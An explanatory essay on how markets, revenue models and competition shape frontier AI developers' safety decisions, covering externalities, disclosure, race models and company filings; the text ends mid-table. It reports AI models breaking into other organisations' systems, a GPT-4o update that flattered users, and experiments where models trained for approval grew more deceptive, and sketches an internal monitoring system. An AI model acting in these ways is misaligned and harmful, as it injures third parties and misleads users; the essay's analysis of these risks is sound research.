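# Can commercial incentives be redirected toward safer AI decisions, and where do markets fail to correct them?

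## When does the market reward an AI company for being safe?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They depend on paying customers and on investors who fund training, and their rivals offer close substitutes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time a company devotes to reducing the harm a model may do, and it competes with other uses of those resources. It is sometimes still profitable, because an unsafe product would lose sales, raise costs or lower the company's valuation. Market correction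 occurs when this kind of pressure changes a company's behaviour without a direct order from government.

### The decisions, and who bears the harm

In 2026, two companies held back training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's answers and actions and adjusts the model toward higher scores) and an open-ended hold on the company's largest planned run. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training until at least January 2027, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Models at this stage may have no buyers yet, but they can already hurt people outside the company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins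 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September 2026, in which their models got into the computer systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without selling it to customers. It first puts the company's own systems at risk. The larger worry is that staff will use a new model to build its successor faster than anyone can check the result, and that a failure there could harm the public. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model help with research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investors' demand for fast releases.

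A released model can harm customers or the people they use it against. A developer can restrict access to a model without withholding it entirely. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model can discover security holes that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks on many hardened systems, with no need for step-by-step human direction. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced of these features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The people with the most to lose from looser access run the systems attackers would target, and they may not be OpenAI's customers.

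Developers also decide how a model talks to users, and bad decisions there mainly harm the users themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger instead of telling them what was true or useful. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

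### Why a safer choice may not pay

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this for a firm that deploys a capable AI system and may suffer a security breach as a result. The breach has probability p, costs the firm L, and costs outsiders e dollars for each dollar the firm loses. The total expected damage is (1 + e) × p × L, but the firm counts only p × L, a share of 1/(1 + e). If outsiders lose four dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the firm bears a fifth of the harm. In the model, a planner who counted all the harm would deploy the same amount of AI as the firm or less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to racing developers, each of which bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

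The market can fail to reward safety even when the buyer is the one who gets hurt, because buyers may not be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. They then have no reason to pay more for the safe model, and its maker has less reason to bear the cost of making it safe. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market in *When Life Gives You AI*. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to an AI system from a pool that included some bad ones. Without any information about the systems, they relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. A label showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough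 to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool.

That is encouraging for disclosure, but accuracy on a fixed task is much easier to put on a label than safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a buyer comparing scores would have seen almost no sign of the problem. Sellers also choose what to publish, and Erlei and colleagues point out that AI providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest.

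Another difficulty is that rivals can copy safety research. It is in part a public good: one company's use of a finding leaves just as much for others, and it is hard to make them pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that such research tends to need money up front, and concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply. The worry about copying applies much less to the daily expense of using the research, as OpenAI's monitoring of its own models shows. OpenAI has publicly described a system in which detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. A competitor can copy that outline for free but would still have to pay to run the system, which OpenAI says takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A similar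 problem can arise between a company that supplies a model and the firms that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) argues that the supplier may underinvest in safety when it is not fully paid for the benefit.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer can run a safety test that costs $50 million. The test reduces the chance that the model causes $2 billion in harm, from 4% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $80 million to $20 million, so the test saves society $60 million on average, $10 million more than it costs.

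Now suppose the company bears 20% of any harm and other people bear the rest. The test costs $50 million but saves the company only 20% of $60 million, or $12 million, so the company skips it. To break even on the test, the company would have to bear about 83% of the harm ($50 million divided by $60 million).

The figure is that high because the test's benefit to society only just exceeds its cost. If the possible harm were $10 billion, the same test would save $300 million on average. The company's 20% share of that saving would be $60 million, so it would run the test out of self-interest. A company can therefore act well without bearing all of a harm. With a 20% share of the original $2 billion harm, it would buy any equally effective test that costs less than $12 million, but skip those that cost between $12 million and $60 million, even though they would benefit society. If customers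 together paid $38 million more for a tested model, the company would break even without any change in who bears the harm.

The example is optimistic in assuming that the company knows the odds. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A manager defending a $50 million test will therefore rarely have trustworthy estimates like the example's 4% and 1% to show the board.

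### Five conditions for market correction

Customers who leave, investors who sell and victims who sue can all make a company bear a larger share of the harm it causes. Five conditions have to hold for that share to become large enough and for the company to change course as a result.

1. Somebody who is able to punish the company sees the difference in safety. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and it did so after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Customers and investors who knew nothing of the break-ins in the months between had nothing to react to.

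2. People can trace the harm to the company. OpenAI itself did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, as Fortune (2026) reported. After AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce found tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

3. The loss reaches the company, through lost sales, a legal claim, a higher insurance premium or a lower share price. Outsiders are in a weak position here, because they cannot cancel a subscription they never had.

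4. The company can pay. If the harm exceeds everything it owns and everything its insurance covers, the excess does not deter it, and economists then call the company judgment-proof.

5. The company and the market survive to learn. An accident that costs a developer some of its customers gives that developer and its rivals a reason to be more careful next time. No such adjustment follows a harm that destroys the company, or one so large that there is no functioning market afterwards.

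A company may also behave safely when some of these conditions fail, because its managers think it is right or expect regulation. Amodei has said no safety incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay and that the company acted to hold itself to a higher standard. OpenAI paused training after a break-in that had become public, which looks more like a response to outside pressure. But OpenAI says it paused because of the growing risk of its models. So a pause alone is weak evidence that the market rewarded caution.

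### The case for market governance and the case against relying on it

The case for markets rests on AI risk also being a business risk. Large firms hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure what might go wrong, so companies can make money by measuring and reducing the danger. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, see four ways for this to shape developers' behaviour: insurers can charge risky customers more, auditors can check companies' claims, large buyers can write safety standards into their contracts, and investors can examine a company before investing. All four groups need comparable information, so the paper proposes standard disclosures, including how much computing power a developer uses for safety work each quarter. Safer companies would then raise capital on better terms and win more contracts, and competitors would copy them.

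The examples Tomei and colleagues draw from other industries are useful partly because they show conditions that help market pressure work. After Zoom came under scrutiny for weak encryption, it hired outside security firms and strengthened its product. The people at risk were largely Zoom's users, who could switch to another service. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements and lost 55% of its market value. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with pushing the company to improve its governance and safety. But the spill had an obvious source, and BP was rich enough to pay. Part of what it paid was for legal claims, not a result of market pressure, and it paid all of it after the spill had happened.

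Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society, and their formula for valuing an AI investment shows why. The risk-adjusted value of a project is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the investor's expected financial return, σ(X) is how widely that return may vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes the variation. The paper acknowledges that this formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone explicitly adds it. A project that endangers only outsiders therefore gets the same value as an otherwise identical harmless one if those outsiders cannot make the company pay.

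The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms that fall on third parties. The incentive is weaker still when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. It is unclear who would owe damages, because responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the user. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its argument about incentives does not include a measure of how much safety investment is missing.

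Both positions treat AI risk as a market failure, but they differ over which failure matters most. If the main problem is that buyers, insurers and investors cannot see the risk, standard disclosure and independent audits should help a great deal, and the experiment by Erlei and colleagues gives some support for that. Better information for buyers will help much less if the main problem is that the harm falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of sexual images that a user makes of somebody without consent. The victim is harmed, while the person who chose the tool may have wanted exactly that feature, and a more accurate label would not deter him.

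## How does the way an AI company earns money shape its choices?

A company's revenue structure is the mix of ways customers pay it, such as usage fees, subscriptions, advertising and licences, and the commitments that this income must cover. It determines how much the company gains from one more hour of use, one more user or an earlier release, and therefore how much it gives up by being cautious. Outsiders long had to guess at these amounts for Anthropic, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, removed much of the guesswork. An amendment a week later added results for the third quarter, in which Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

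The financial figures in a prospectus deserve more trust than its warnings about the future. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one. A warning that safety work may slow growth is therefore evidence that managers consider this possible, but not that they have ever cut safety work to protect growth.

### Usage fees

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers based on how much they use Claude and which model they use. These usage fees brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest, according to Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls this usage-based pricing its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to keep supplying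 most of its revenue.

An AI company that charges by usage earns more for every extra hour its models work. This gives it a reason to build agents (systems in which a model carries out a long task by itself) that run longer with fewer interruptions. Refusals reduce billable work, and so do safeguards that make an agent wait for a person's approval. But customers see the bill and have good reason to ask whether the extra hours were worth paying for. A business that pays for each answer will not want a model that pads its answers or keeps staff chatting.

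Usage fees give an AI company a financial reason to delay action against customers who break its rules. Anthropic, for example, keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.24 billion in revenue for the period.

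A company also has a legitimate reason to take time, since acting hastily would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic expects the share to fall as its enforcement improves. Its commercial interest favours strictness for some violations, such as distillation, in which another developer trains its own system on Claude's answers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that distillation can bring Anthropic revenue and that the company has been working to limit it. The developer may later compete with Anthropic, whereas a paying customer who uses Claude for fraud poses no such threat to its sales.

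Usage fees also reward early releases, because customers move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic lists Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons its quarterly growth rose from 48% at the end of 2025 to 132% at the start of 2026. Prices also fall quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20%, and after a cut of that size, usage must rise 25% to bring in the same revenue. If rivals keep releasing new models, an extra month of testing before launch shortens the period when a model is worth most.

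### Subscriptions and free accounts

A subscriber pays a fixed fee for a set amount of use. Within that allowance, an extra hour of use earns the company nothing and uses computing power, so the most profitable subscriber pays every month and rarely logs in. The company wants subscribers to renew, or to upgrade to a more expensive plan when their allowance runs out.

Charging a flat subscription fee affects two safety choices. The first is how much computing power to spend on checking conversations for danger, because the company pays for those checks out of a fee that does not rise with use. The second is how readily the model should agree with users, because people renew a service they enjoy, and they may enjoy a model that agrees with them.

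Free accounts strengthen the second incentive. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* reports that Anthropic pays to serve people who use Claude for free and warns investors that they "may never convert to paid plans". The company recovers that cost only if enough of them like the product and decide to pay for it, so the first impression a model makes has commercial value.

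### Enterprise contracts

Large businesses supply much of the money, mostly through the same usage fees. In the twelve months to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and about 250 of them brought at least $10 million. The customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had cut back or left. For such a company, persuading an existing customer to hand over more of its work can bring in more money than finding a new customer.

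Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Some big customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Customers this large can demand stronger security and more reliable models, but also fewer restrictions.

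In February 2026 the US Department of Defense broke off talks with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal appeals court upheld a supply-chain-risk designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to review the decision, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic kept its policy at some commercial risk, since it warns that the dispute could spread to its other customers and partners. But government contracts brought in less than 2% of its revenue, so refusing one of its five largest customers would be a harder test.

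Anthropic also depends on the companies that resell its models. Sales through cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. These companies also rent Anthropic its computing power and develop competing models, and Anthropic warns that they could favour their own products. A long gap between Claude releases would give them more reason to do so.

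### Advertising

When an AI product is funded by advertising, advertisers pay for it instead of its users. Longer conversations create more places for advertisements, and each additional user enlarges the audience, even without buying a subscription. The company therefore gains from keeping people talking. Subscriptions do not directly reward this, and business customers who pay by usage would resist it. The company also gains from learning what users want and steering them toward advertisers. These incentives bear on whether the model encourages people to stay longer than is good for them, how much it remembers about them, and whether its recommendations are honest.

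OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and metered access to its models. In February 2026 it added advertising, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a "last resort" in 2024. Digiday reports that advertising reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion in less than 200 days, which equals only about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The larger change is that OpenAI can now earn money from every free user of ChatGPT, and can earn more the longer they stay.

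Anthropic, by contrast, has pledged not to place sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, and it paid for Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's decision. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) also found no advertising model in the prospectus. In announcing the pledge, however, Anthropic said it would keep building features that help people "find, compare, or buy products". If Claude chose a product for a user and the seller paid Anthropic a commission, the screen would show no advertisement, but the conflict of interest would be much the same.

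Digiday expects Anthropic's pledge against advertising to weaken now that the company has public shareholders. Netflix resisted advertising for years, then introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements in 2022, the same year its share price sank after its first loss of subscribers in a decade. The comparison is reasonable, but the people Digiday quotes work in advertising and would like another place to sell it. Anthropic also depends far less on consumers than Netflix does. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, so advertising would mainly help it pay for free accounts. The temptation to run advertisements would grow if business revenue stalled while the number of free users kept rising.

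### Free models that support another business

Some developers give away open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so extra use brings the developer no fee and costs it nothing. The developer may still gain if the model improves its other products, attracts customers to its cloud service or undercuts a rival's product. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to pay for this strategy, while Anthropic earns substantially all its revenue from AI.

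The main safety choice here is whether to publish the model. Once people have their own copies, the developer cannot monitor what they do, close the account of someone who misuses the model or withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI could begin withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on computers it controlled. On the other hand, a company with another source of income, such as advertising, can better afford to delay its next model.

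Open models also increase the pressure on companies that sell access. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, Yeni Şafak reports. If that is right, a leading developer that delays by a month while everyone else continues loses roughly a quarter of its lead over free alternatives. Customers will still pay for a better model, though. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

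### How fixed commitments raise the cost of delay

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and supporting infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due in those twelve months.

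Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. Either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in early 2027. But Anthropic must pay most of its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total about $269 billion, whether or not it uses the computing power.

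AI developers book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, partly because flexible terms are expensive. Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term terms that cost significantly more than multiyear ones, and it names this as a primary cause of its third-quarter operating loss. Once the capacity is available, Anthropic must pay for it on schedule, but the income to do so comes mainly from customers who can choose to use Claude less next month. Anthropic tells investors that it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that releasing more capable models is essential to growth. This puts it under financial pressure to release models, because holding one back delays new income without reducing the bills.

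A computing bill that the company must pay either way still affects its decision about when to release a model, because the commitment changes what the company saves by waiting. Suppose a finished model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, and serving those customers would take $550 million of computing power. The $1 billion is invented. The $550 million is 55% of that, which matches the share of revenue that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, although Anthropic's spending also covers training.

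If the company rents computing power only when it needs it, an extra month of testing loses $1 billion in sales but saves $550 million in rent, for a net cost of $450 million. If it has already promised to pay for the computing power, it saves nothing and the month costs the full $1 billion. The commitment more than doubles the cost of the extra testing without changing how dangerous the model is.

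That calculation assumes the computing power would sit idle. When capacity is scarce, a company that postpones a training run can use the same machines to serve customers of its existing models or to do safety research, so the delay costs less. Anthropic's purchases of expensive short-term capacity suggest it was short of computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The example fits better when a large block of new capacity arrives before there is enough demand for it. Anthropic expects such periods and has warned that its operating margins may shrink when large blocks arrive.

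Cash makes it less likely that a delay will leave a company unable to pay its bills. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice its commitments for the following twelve months. It then expected about $79.4 billion from its share offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale of shares to business partners raised another $26 billion. The total, about $237 billion, would cover more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate without any revenue, though the annual bill will probably rise. A pause of a few weeks threatens Anthropic's growth and its position against rivals, but not its survival.

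Amodei made a similar point on the day of the listing, saying that the money put Anthropic in a stronger position to take as long as necessary over safety and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Before the listing, the company did delay the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic's later six-week postponement of a training run counts against the strictest version of that reading.

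But six weeks is a modest test of a commitment that may one day require a much longer wait. Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's core business plan as having its models improve their successors, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Under that plan, holding a model back from internal research would also hurt the business, even before the model has any customers.

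### What happens when developers train for approval

Most of the argument so far concerns what a company would gain from a choice. There is also direct evidence of how training a model toward something commercially useful affects the model.

People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update describes this mechanism. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's tests before release did not specifically measure sycophancy.

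El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the same kind of problem in an experiment. They had language models compete for the approval of simulated audiences by selling products, running for election and posting on social media, then trained the models on the winning messages. The models became more persuasive and less honest.

| Setting | Competitive gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
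| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The most striking result was on social media, where the models produced nearly three times as much disinformation alongside a small gain in engagement. These are relative increases, however, and a large one can start from a low base. The bad behaviour appeared even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful, so a developer that trains for sales or engagement cannot rely on an honesty instruction to prevent it.

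The simulated audiences judged only the messages and never experienced the products they bought or the politicians they elected. A real seller who lies may lose customers when they find out, though this check is weaker where people rarely discover the lie, as with much false content on social media. So the experiment shows that training for approval can make a model more deceptive, but it probably overstates how well deception works over time.

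### Did the revenue structure cause the decision?

Showing that a company made a particular decision because of how it earns money takes further evidence. Advertising revenue cannot explain the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, because ChatGPT did not carry advertisements until ten months later. Subscription revenue might explain it, because users who like a model are more likely to keep using it and paying. But a charity with no revenue might also train on users' ratings, because they are a plentiful measure of whether an answer helped and are cheap to collect.

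OpenAI's account shows that a training signal based on approval probably contributed to the sycophancy. It does not show that anyone chose the signal, or released the model despite warnings, to raise revenue. To establish that motive, a researcher would need records of how managers weighed the decision, or a comparison between similar companies that earn money differently. A comparison of ChatGPT before and after it introduced advertisements would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI was also changing the underlying models.

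The same caution applies to Anthropic. Its revenue from rule-breaking customers proves that enforcement has a financial cost, but not that Anthropic enforced its rules more slowly because of it. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. It is useful that the company acknowledges this incentive, but it has also delayed training despite it. We can therefore tell which way a company's sources of revenue push its decisions, but not how strongly.

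### Do paying users punish bad behaviour?

A company that depends on paying customers has a strong reason not to annoy them, which is a serious objection to the idea that commercial pressure makes models worse. A business that finds Claude inventing facts or damaging its files can move its work elsewhere. If the business pays by usage, the company loses revenue as soon as the business uses the model less. Sycophancy can also be a defect for these buyers, since a programmer needs to be told when code is broken.

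Anthropic's third-quarter results give the objection some support. Revenue grew by 47%, down from about 145% the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models, problems with how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable model, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. This is an informed interpretation of the figures, and he notes that seasonal habits may also have contributed. If he is right, customers noticed what they disliked, and their reaction helped slow Anthropic's revenue growth within months. Data retention affects privacy, which is closer to safety than speed or price is.

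However, customers react to many things besides safety. Business customers were already objecting to the cost of AI in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing. A developer that loses customers over price has less money for safety work and a reason to make its safeguards cheaper to run. Some people also reward behaviour that harms them. Users in OpenAI's trial, for example, preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

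Customers have even less reason to punish a company for harm to others. Anthropic disclosed during the third quarter that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and its revenue from each of its five largest customers reached a record high that quarter. Those customers might have spent more without the disclosure, and large companies cannot always change suppliers within weeks, but any business Anthropic lost from them over the break-ins was too little to stop their spending from rising.

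## Does competition make AI developers more careful or less?

Customers can leave a company whose AI model they dislike only if a competitor sells a good substitute. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to fix the faults that customers notice, but it also makes extra testing more expensive. Economists have modeled both effects mathematically, and two models from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would suit their industry as a whole. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more competitors make a catastrophe more likely. Both results follow from assumptions rather than data on what companies have done, so the disagreement must come from differences in those assumptions.

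### Firms that build on the same AI model

Tsoy's model has one upstream provider, which supplies an AI model, and at least two downstream firms, which build products on it and compete for the same consumers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by training the AI model on more safety data. They act in this order:

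1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm negotiates with the provider over the fee for using the AI model.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and consumer demand sets the prices.

Each firm aims for a total amount of safety training, k_m, which it measures in training examples:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

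A firm with k safety examples loses Ab/k^β to avoidable accidents, where b is the extra accident cost that comes from having too little safety data, A is how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise, and β is how quickly more data makes accidents rarer. One more example saves the firm about βAb/k^(β+1), so it keeps buying examples until that saving falls to λ, the price of one more. If β is 1, the number it buys, k_m, is the square root of bA/λ, so a firm whose accidents become four times as costly will double its safety training.

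The provider's training counts toward this total, but it helps each firm less than training on the firm's own data. Each firm makes up any shortfall, and does nothing if the provider has already done enough.

Competing firms aim for more safety training than would maximise their joint profit, because safety increases a firm's sales. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but across the industry the competitors' losses cancel them out. If β is 1 and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that two firms each aim for about 15% more safety training than would maximise the industry's joint profit, and that five firms each aim for about 53% more.

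Even so, adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer. With five firms instead of two, each firm sells less and so has less to lose from accidents, and its target is about 17% lower. Firms can also invest more than is best for the industry without investing too much for the public, because the industry's profit leaves out any harm to consumers that firms do not pay for.

### Why the provider may do too little

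The provider's safety training, unlike a single firm's, improves every firm's product at once. That training is worth more when the provider supplies more firms, and with enough customers the provider may do so much of it that the firms stop doing their own.

But the provider benefits only through the fees it negotiates after it has already paid for the training. If it bargains well enough to get half the gain from each deal, it pays the whole cost of any extra safety training and receives at most half the benefit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates separately, so the provider never receives that joint offer. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy could help fill the gap.

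A provider also invests more in safety when it charges a fixed subscription rather than a usage fee. A usage fee adds to the downstream firm's cost for every sale, so the firm sells less and uses the AI model less. A subscription does not add to the cost of each sale, so the provider can collect more of the benefit of its safety work. For the five firms above, a given improvement in safety earns the provider about 17% more under subscriptions than under usage fees.

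Under Tsoy's subscription, the downstream firm pays for the computing power it uses plus a fixed sum, so the provider doesn't lose money on heavy use, as it would under a flat-rate consumer plan. Subscriptions increase the provider's own safety effort more than they improve the safety of the finished product. If the firms are still doing some safety training themselves, they cut it back as the provider does more, and the total stays at k_m, the level they would have wanted anyway. The product becomes safer only when the provider alone exceeds that level.

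Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The accidents in Tsoy's model happen often enough for developers to learn from them, and the firm that sells the product pays for them. The competing firms use AI models, but a single provider trains those models. When Tsoy adds rival providers in an appendix, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. So even for everyday accidents, Tsoy's model gives no reason to think that competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes them more careful.

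### Developers racing to be first

The first model of a race between AI developers appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams try to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team can get ahead by skipping safety precautions. The fastest team wins, and the precautions it took determine the chance that its AI causes a disaster.

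In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win, by an amount that does not depend on the number of rivals. It also raises the risk of disaster if it wins, but each of n equally matched teams wins only one time in n, so this risk deters a team less when there are more teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, each team's precautions settle at μ/(en), or at 1 if μ/(en) is greater than 1, where μ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking and e is how much the teams hate to lose to each other. If μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e is halved to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, two teams take full precautions, while five have a 60% chance of disaster.

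Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leading team takes just enough risk to stop the second from trying to overtake it, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. With two teams and both settings at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This weakens the case for using disclosure to make markets safer, because a company that publishes evidence of its safety may also reveal how close it is to its rivals.

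Adding teams makes a disaster less likely when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. Teams with that limited knowledge take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Developers divide limited resources between speed, which makes them more likely to build it first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

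They also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above that size, it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to computing power could therefore backfire when there are only a few developers.

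### A simplified race

An invented example, much simpler than the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, shows how firms can knowingly race at a loss. Each of n firms puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to s, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A disaster costs every firm 1, including those that lost or never entered the race.

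A firm's expected payoff is the chance that it wins safely minus the chance that any firm causes a disaster. For firm i, this is [s_i(1 − s_i) − Σs_j²]/Σs_j, where both sums cover all n firms in the race. In equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own share. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero and giving every firm the same share s yields s = (n − 1)/(3n − 1). Each firm's expected payoff is then (1 − (n + 1)s)/n.

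| Firms in the race | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Each firm's expected payoff | Expected payoff of a firm that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
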